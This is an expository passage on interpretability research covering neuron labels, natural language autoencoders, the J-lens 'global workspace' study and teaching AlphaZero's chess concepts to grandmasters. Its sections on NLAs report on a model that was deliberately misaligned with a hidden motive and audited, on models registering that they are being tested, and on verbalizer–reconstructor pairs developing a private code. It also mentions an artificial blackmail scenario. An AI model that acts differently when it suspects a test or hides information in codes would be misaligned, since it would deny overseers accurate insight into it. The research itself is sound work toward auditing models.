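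Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the GPT-2 labels in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). In the first test, they treated a label as a prediction that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. Even for the 0.6 per cent of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained, they measured a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. For a neuron active on 100 texts, a label with those scores would pick out about 78 texts, and the neuron would be active on about 50 of them.

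The second test is whether changing a neuron's activation affects the model in the way the neuron's label implies. If the label is "years after 2000", for example, replacing the activation with one from a text about 1950 should change how the model handles the year. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied. A correctly labeled neuron could still fail this test, since a concept may depend on hundreds of neurons and changing one may do little. But the result counts against the idea that a label names the one place where the model keeps the concept.

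Both the labelling and the first test look only at what activates a neuron. A neuron's effect on the output can be quite different, as with the Llama neuron that promotes "John" but whose automatic description didn't mention the name. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering to show that standard labels often miss what a feature does to the output, and proposed two ways to label the effect directly. One amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. The other skips the rest of the network and scores each token w by

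u_w · d

where d is the feature's direction and u_w is the vector that the model's last step uses to score that token. The tokens with the highest scores supply the label. These labels predicted the effects of steering better than the standard ones, and combining the two kinds worked best on tests of both inputs and outputs. The method also helped to find inputs for some "dead" features, which researchers had thought never activated.

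Labels based on outputs can also be wrong, because amplifying a feature can affect the output through pathways that ordinary inputs never use, as in the three-unit network, and because the shortcut formula ignores everything that later layers do with the feature.

### Turning a whole activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs instead of labelling one feature at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a text z. The *reconstructor* sees only the text and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ(z). Training minimises the average of

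‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

with every activation first scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that lead to a smaller error more likely.

This loss would be just as low if the verbalizer wrote in a private code. In some early runs, the text degenerated into garble while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two safeguards. One is a *warm start* before the main training, in which both copies train on texts by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was given passages cut off at a random point and listed what a language model would probably be attending to there. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the text. Claude was not given the activation, so its texts are guesses.

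The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the style of the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's reward is

−‖h − ĥ(z)‖² − β log(p(z) / p₀(z))

Here p(z) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives the text, p₀(z) is the probability it gave just after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a text has become 100 times as likely, the penalty is 4.6β. Garbled text was very unlikely after the warm start, so it has to improve the reconstruction a great deal to outweigh its penalty.

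The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

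### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of the text by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ. They then replaced the activation h at the line break with

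h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

The result supports only the words that the researchers changed. The same NLA text also quoted a line, about wearing a white jacket, that was not in the prompt. That line appears in both versions, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other should remove most of its contribution.

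One could also object that putting "mouse" into the text merely makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA text, and steering with the difference, made odd answers much more common. The edit mentioned no particular number. (The original behaviour was fragile, and changed with small details of the prompt.)

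Most specific claims in NLA texts are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites figures showing that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were right 64 per cent of the time about a passage's theme, 28 per cent about a named entity and 24 per cent about a detail. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for their themes, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those are more often true.

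### An autoencoder that starts from falsehoods

Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, but for one NLA's warm start they had Claude write entirely false statements related to each passage. When the passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Claude then judged whether the claims in the texts the NLAs produced were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

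| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims after full training (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

The NLA with the false start eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction made the normal NLA less truthful, though it did remove some nonsense. When Zhang and Turner had Claude end every text with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to distinguish activations.

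Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the near tie. The first is that a few true fragments may be enough to reconstruct the state. Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and the paragraph about the last word matters most to the reconstruction. An NLA they trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the falsehoods may follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn, much as lists of numbers carried a preference for owls in subliminal learning. If a verbalizer described every passage about dogs as a bread recipe and every passage about ships as a tax form, the reconstructor could recover the topic perfectly from false descriptions.

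Evidence from other NLAs suggests that both can happen. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took an NLA that Anthropic had released for the same Qwen model, reversed its specific claims one at a time, and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Reversing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2 per cent of them. That figure is a lower bound, because when a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28 per cent of the time. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text. This is consistent with the text containing a few true fragments.

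Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a code in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's texts, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

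Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found only small losses. This is good evidence against a code in the exact choice of words, but weaker evidence against a code in the content, which these changes mostly preserve. For example, a bread recipe that stands for dogs would still be a bread recipe in French.

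The false-start experiment is limited because Zhang and Turner used one small, dated model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup. Even their normal NLA was far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so a better reconstruction doesn't imply truer text. Plausibility is also judged against the passage, but an NLA text is supposed to describe the model's state. The mention of a rabbit at the line break would count as unsupported by the words so far, though it was probably the most informative claim in the text.

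Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the standard training on three open models. Between 78 and 84 per cent of the claims made by the finished NLAs had no support in the passage, and an index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.) The texts were still useful, because another model could use them alone to pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. When one passage gave the real name of the singer known as Jonn Hart, the NLA text conveyed that a real name was being given but supplied three wrong ones.

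### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such results follow from what the reconstruction test rewards. The text has to identify the activation for the reconstructor, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does. They imagine a text that describes a state as a response to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also as the model's decision to soften bad news. If the part about the words is enough for the reconstructor to identify the state, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

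An intervention could separate these versions, since they predict different things. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but Šekrst and Geld respond that all the deleted claims were about the passage, and none were about what the model was doing with it. Deleting a false claim related to the passage also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that claims help reconstruction more when they are closer to the right topic. True claims may help most simply because they are the closest.

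Anthropic doesn't present the reconstruction score as proof that a text is true. Its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that the texts can be wrong about the model's reasoning as well as about the passage, and says that the company tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491. NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. NLA texts suggested that it had been treating the user as a Russian speaker from early on, and the researchers later found training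 examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Both checks were real tests because either could have failed to support the texts.

Šekrst and Geld accept these checks but point out that they are hardest to carry out where auditors most need them. Anthropic reports that NLA texts showed signs of the model suspecting a test on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate fell, or at least didn't rise, when researchers made test prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that only registered a benchmark's formatting would behave the same way, and "suspects" implies more than registering formatting.

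In a third check, the researchers steered the model with a vector derived from prompts stating that it was being tested, and the NLA texts mentioned testing more often. This result is harder to attribute to formatting. It suggests that the verbalizer can detect such a state when researchers induce it, but doesn't establish that the state is present whenever the text mentions a test.

A verbalizer may also draw on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied older methods for putting activations into words. On six sets of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 64 per cent when it saw only the input text, the same as a trained verbalizer that read the activations. When a verbalizer knew facts that the target model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge.

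In one of the best results for NLAs, auditing agents had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent with other tools. But the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same hidden knowledge in its own weights, and its descriptions may have come from there rather than from the activations. That matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation represents, though an auditor may not care, since the knowledge is true of the model either way.

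Šekrst and Geld suggest extending the rabbit experiment into a routine check. A researcher would edit only the clause about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for that clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with the effect the clause describes.

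### Do the words help to predict behaviour?

A true account of what a state does should help someone predict how the model will behave when its input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and had a strong language model predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, with or without a tool for reading the target model's activations.

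None of the tools improved the predictions, whether NLAs, labelled SAE features or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. The result held for predictors from three companies. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The tools sometimes revealed something useful and sometimes misled the predictor. NLA texts usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that mattered, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. This is roughly what we should expect if reconstruction rewards identifying a state but not explaining it.

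The predictor could already read the whole conversation, which is a strong baseline, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't let it use the tools to intervene. So the experiment shows that NLA texts added nothing useful to what a capable reader could infer from the conversation, but not that they contain no causal information.

A model's ordinary explanations of its own answers have done better on a similar test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict what each would decide about a slightly different patient. When the predictors saw the first model's explanation, 11 to 37 per cent of the gap between their accuracy without it and perfect accuracy closed. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. These were simple yes-or-no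 decisions based on a few listed facts, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### What the missing variance leaves open

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. That figure depends on several things besides how much of an activation words can't express.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) depends partly on training. About a day and a half of reinforcement learning raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, although English did not become more expressive in that time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the FVE was still growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The texts are also limited to under 500 tokens, which is too short to list a thousand telephone numbers that a model had memorised, even though ordinary digits can express them.

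A verbalizer can also leave out facts it could have stated. Dingeto's artificial market scenes included some facts that could each be described in one word. Probes recovered these facts from the activations 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent.

A true description can explain none of the variance. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The word "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), the same as all four, so the word can't improve the reconstruction. Lek and colleagues designed a reward that gives credit for narrowing the possibilities. On Gemma 3 12B, it reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78 to 61 per cent while the texts remained about as useful.

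Explained variance also doesn't measure influence on the output. Suppose the four inputs to the toy network with two hidden units are equally common. A text that gave only x1 would explain half the variance of the hidden layer, and so would a text that gave only x2, but only x1 affects the output. The unexplained half could therefore contain everything the network uses or none of it. NLAs also scale every activation to length 1, so the variance calculation leaves out anything a network stores in the length.

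Researchers could put the reconstructed activation back into the model, as they have done with SAEs, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. This would show whether the part missing from the reconstruction affects behaviour, but not whether a longer text, a better verbalizer or a probe with the right labels could describe it.

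## Do language models act on information they cannot put into words?

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder is a separately trained copy of the model, so its omissions tell us little about what the model itself could report. In the J-space study, Anthropic instead looked for internal states that make the model likely to say particular words, then changed or removed those states and tested what the model could still do. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

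### From an activation to a list of words

The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change to an activation h in layer ℓ at token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that token and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, so a table of numbers (the Jacobian) can record it. Each entry measures how fast one number in the final activation changes with one number in h. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

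J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and apply the model's own last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W_U gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, and this direction is called the token's J-lens vector.

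The averaging matters because a state's effect in a single passage combines its general tendency to produce a word with its particular use in that passage. Suppose a state for France raises the score of "France" by 1 in every context. It also raises one other word by 2, depending on the context: "Paris" when the answer is a capital, "French" when it is a language, "euro" when it is a currency and "Europe" when it is a continent. In the first context alone, the lens would return "Paris". Across all four, "France" averages 1 and each of the other words averages 0.5, so the lens would return "France".

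When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens readings showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The tuned lens, an older method that trains a linear map to predict the model's output, tends to show the final answer too early. The J-lens is worse at predicting the next token, but removing its directions changes the model's output on multi-step questions about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's directions.

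The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can produce almost any activation. Anthropic therefore restricts the *J-space* to sparse combinations, usually of at most 25 vectors, with no negative weights.

Suppose each of the three directions that illustrated superposition, 120 degrees apart in a plane, belongs to a word. Combinations of two directions cover the whole plane, but if we allow only one direction at a time, the J-space is just three rays. The activation (0.6, 0.8) is then outside the J-space. Its J-space part is the nearest point on a ray, (0.6, 0), which has 36 per cent of the activation's squared length, and the remainder is (0, 0.8). In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

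### Two parts of the same concept

To find out whether the small J-space part has a special role, the researchers first derived concept vectors without using the lens. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the median vector.

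The researchers then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When it was about to name soccer, they replaced one part of the soccer vector with the same part of another sport's vector. They counted the swap as successful if the new sport entered the model's five most likely answers.

A second test used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers also made vectors for the middle step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. The J-space part of these vectors held about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. A swap counted as successful if the matching new answer was the model's top answer.

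| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: success (%) | Two-step question: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the concept | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder acts by putting the concept into the J-space in later layers. The researchers prevented this by resetting the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an unaltered run. The remainder then had little or no effect, so most of its influence on these answers had passed through the J-space.

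The naming result partly follows from the method, which picks directions for their effect on words. The researchers also scaled all the naming swaps to the same size. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so this scaling made it roughly four times larger relative to the remainder. The 59 and 5 per cent figures therefore measure the effects of equally large changes, not each part's contribution in an ordinary run.

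The two-step result is harder to explain this way, because the model uses "spider" without saying it. Swapping this middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the answer. This weakens the objection that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the answer.

Neel Nanda examined this objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of replies that Anthropic invited. Nanda's group replicated the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens made from 25 passages. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the objection still applies to those prompts.

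A J-lens vector can also help the model avoid saying the word it represents. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier layers of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often.

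### Reporting French while writing Spanish

A model can also use information without relying on the J-space. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that never mentioned the language, then swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
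| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed nearly every time, while the output on the last two tasks hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often for all five, so a word can be present in the J-space without the task depending on it.

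The swap changed only the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses a different route to continue the text than to name its language, but not that it can't report the information on that route.

Character counts are a stronger case, because they can be missing from the J-space altogether. In one example, the model had to continue a text with lines about 46 characters long. It broke the line in roughly the right place, but no number appeared in the readings. Swapping every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked for the line length instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The pattern held across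 11 passages.

Exchanging number words did not move the line break, but this is weak evidence by itself, since the exchange can do little where no number words are active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, moving an activation along the curve that represents the count changed the model's line-break prediction. If Sonnet 4.5 has a similar mechanism, its count influences the line break even though the J-space contains no word for it.

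Even so, the model can state the count when asked. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the same information passes from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand. They are neuroscientists who use verbal report as a criterion in their work on people. On their reading, the model can report the count even though it doesn't do so during line breaking.

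The results for grammar are similar. When the model had to supply the next word of a passage, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readings. When it had to name the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

The researchers also compared J-lens readings with probes for the same properties, after removing the J-space part of each probe. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list of words. Asking the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the J-space but hardly moved the probe for Python code. A model can therefore represent a property of the text without activating the property's name, or activate the name with little change to that representation.

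### Answers without the steps behind them

A model may be able to report a result but not how it got there. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They suspect that the J-space has the same limit, though they don't think researchers have documented this well enough yet.

When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Anthropic found J-lens vectors for 21, 42, 49 and "doubled". Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely (63 × 2 + 7 = 133), and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 more likely (63 + 7 = 70). Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7 = 70). This is some evidence that later steps in the calculation use these intermediate values.

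However, exchanging 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, and only its result enters. If so, the model could report "21" without being able to report the operations that produced it. This isn't proof, because the lens may have missed how the model represents the two numbers.

If the model cannot report these operations, they may still have a fairly short symbolic description, as do the circles that researchers found other language models use to add. The operations would then be knowledge that the model cannot verbalize but that researchers could describe symbolically.

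### What survives without the J-space

To find out how widely the model depends on the J-space, the researchers tested it on 14 tasks while removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, because removing it might simply have stopped the model from giving its answer.

| Result of the heaviest ablation | Tasks |
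|---|---|
| Little or no loss | General-knowledge multiple choice, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Well below the intact, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, answering trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Less loss when the model wrote out its steps | School mathematics problems, tested with and without written steps |

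Anthropic thinks the tasks the model still does well are mostly automatic, while those it does worse on need knowledge that it assembles from context and uses flexibly. The mathematics results fit this explanation, since the model no longer has to hold an intermediate result internally once it has written it down.

But the tasks also differ in what the model has to produce. It could still do those that let it choose from a few options or copy from a passage, while most of the tasks it did worse on required new text. This difference may matter for the conclusion in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. The multiple-choice results support that conclusion, but on trivia questions without options, the model scored well below Haiku. The model may still have the facts but need the J-space to retrieve them or put them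 into an answer.

If a model can still do a task after the procedure removes J-space directions, that is only moderate evidence that the task doesn't need the J-space. The procedure removed ten directions, but the researchers estimate that about 25 are typically active at once. In the invited commentary, Nanda adds that each J-lens vector is an imperfect estimate of the direction the model uses, so removing it takes away only part of the concept. Information that seems to act outside the J-space may therefore be part of a J-space concept that the procedure didn't fully remove.

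Dehaene and Naccache suggested a more controlled test, which keeps the task the same and varies how long the model must hold information. The model learns from examples that a list starting with "violin" ends with "river". In some lists the two words are adjacent, and in others unrelated words come between them. In preliminary results, the model could still complete the pair after J-space ablation when the words were adjacent, but it did worse across longer gaps.

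### Outside the J-space but not beyond words

The other 90 per cent or more of the variance may include knowledge that can be put into words, partly because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. The model's tokenizer splits "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" into pieces, so neither word has its own vector. In a scenario involving blackmail, the lens could show only "black".

The researchers made vectors for longer words using a method they call a *template lens*. They had Claude write passages that led up to each of about 12,700 words, averaged the activations where the word would come next, and adjusted each average to separate it from those for the other words. In a test question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the new vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the first tokens of their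 names did not. The representation of Tchaikovsky had a name and already influenced the answer, but the original lens had no entry for it.

A further extension, the *oracle lens*, trains a model to propose whole phrases. At one point in a prompt containing buggy code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake much better than a list of separate words could. In Haiku 4.5, ten such phrases explained an average of 31 per cent of the variance in the activations, though a rescaling makes this figure hard to compare with the J-space's 10 per cent. Any boundary drawn with the J-lens therefore depends partly on which words and phrases researchers include.

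The lens also measures only average, first-order effects. Suppose a state raises the score of "seven" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average is 0, so the lens would miss the state, even if the model could report it when asked. For a similar reason, the lens could miss information stored in an activation's length, as in the small recurrent networks that kept a sequence at several scales.

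Numbers may be an example of one of these problems. The researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts that asked different questions about it. The correct answer for the new concept came first in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words. Anthropic suggests that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of them may not line up with the vectors for the number words. The swap results fit both explanations. The researchers also don't know whether the first third of the layers, where the readings are mostly noise, lacks reportable content or stores it in a form that the lens can't read.

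In the invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", which would contain exactly the representations that the model can access. The J-space may cover only part of the W-space. It has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", whereas the W-space might have one representation for "sheepdog", which may not be a single token, and different ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Butlin and his colleagues think the evidence strongly supports there being some specially accessible representations, but are less sure that these form a single system.

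Much of what lies outside the J-space can also be described in ordinary words, so a state's absence from the J-space doesn't make it indescribable. Excluding features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15 per cent of sparse autoencoder features in any layer pointed clearly towards a few J-lens vectors. Features outside the J-space included one for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. People can describe these easily, even though the lens gives words unrelated to their apparent meaning.

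The J-lens sometimes describes a feature better than a person would. One feature was most active on technical prose, including passages about neutron capture and a conference in Tallinn, so a person might have labelled it "technical exposition". The J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The researchers tested this reading with an artificial blackmail scenario. When they suppressed the feature, the number of runs in which the model's output stated that it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. The feature seems to respond to text that looks fabricated, which a person looking only at the topics could easily miss.

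The J-space isn't fully readable either. Anthropic reports that its researchers can't make sense of some of the word lists and don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name or something they have failed to recognize. A sensible list can also leave out structure. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate which is the animal, which is the property and which is the answer.

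Nanda's account of why the J-lens works suggests that unreportable states might be more common among those that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit reads. Many parts of a model may use the information that a text is about basketball, so it is efficient for them all to use the same direction. In some contexts one of those parts will produce the word "basketball", which ties the direction to the word. A state used by only two circuits doesn't benefit from a shared direction in this way, so it may not become tied to a word. It could strongly affect the output in a few situations and hardly show up in an average over ordinary text.

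To show that the model can't report such a state, a researcher would first have to find the state by another method and then ask the model about it in many different ways, because even the character count entered the J-space only when a question required it.

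## Is a missing description a gap in vocabulary or a limit in principle?

A researcher might find a state that the model can't report and still have no words for it. Someone may supply the words later, as happened with a model's representation of the Othello board, where labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" worked after "black" and "white" had failed. Or the state may have no description short enough for anyone to use. Some of the best evidence for the first possibility comes from chess, where researchers have tried to teach people what a network has learned.

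### Chess ideas missing from human games

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept makes it prefer that line, and looked for a direction v in the activations along which the preferred line scores higher than the rejected ones. If zₜ⁺ is the activation t moves into the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same depth in a rejected line, the condition is

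v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

The inequality is reversed for a concept that AlphaZero avoids. The method also favours sparse vectors, in which most entries are zero. The search requires no labels, so unlike a probe, it can find a concept that no one has proposed.

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tested whether another network could learn each vector's concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

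The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers reconstructed each vector twice, once from activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and once from activations on the same number of positions from human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors. Fewer than 2 per cent of candidates passed both filters.

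Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, which were never defined for them. They then studied only the moves in AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 42 |
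| 2 | 12 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 38 | 44 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 puzzles to 24, though the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. Because each player was compared only with their own earlier score, easier puzzles or growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style could explain some of the improvement.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the shelter of Black's king, and then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because of that weakness. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained its point in ordinary chess terms. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the concept's four puzzles beforehand, and found it in two of four afterwards.

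A strong player can thus describe what AlphaZero is doing in a given position, but the concept behind several such positions is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe one such concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description fits a great deal of good chess and wouldn't be enough to find the move.

The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows. It's weaker evidence that anyone can describe it, because the grandmasters learned from examples and may have gained a skill that they can't put into words, like the typist who can't draw a keyboard. We also can't infer how much of AlphaZero's other knowledge people could learn, since the researchers had discarded nearly everything that another network couldn't learn.

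### Training a new word

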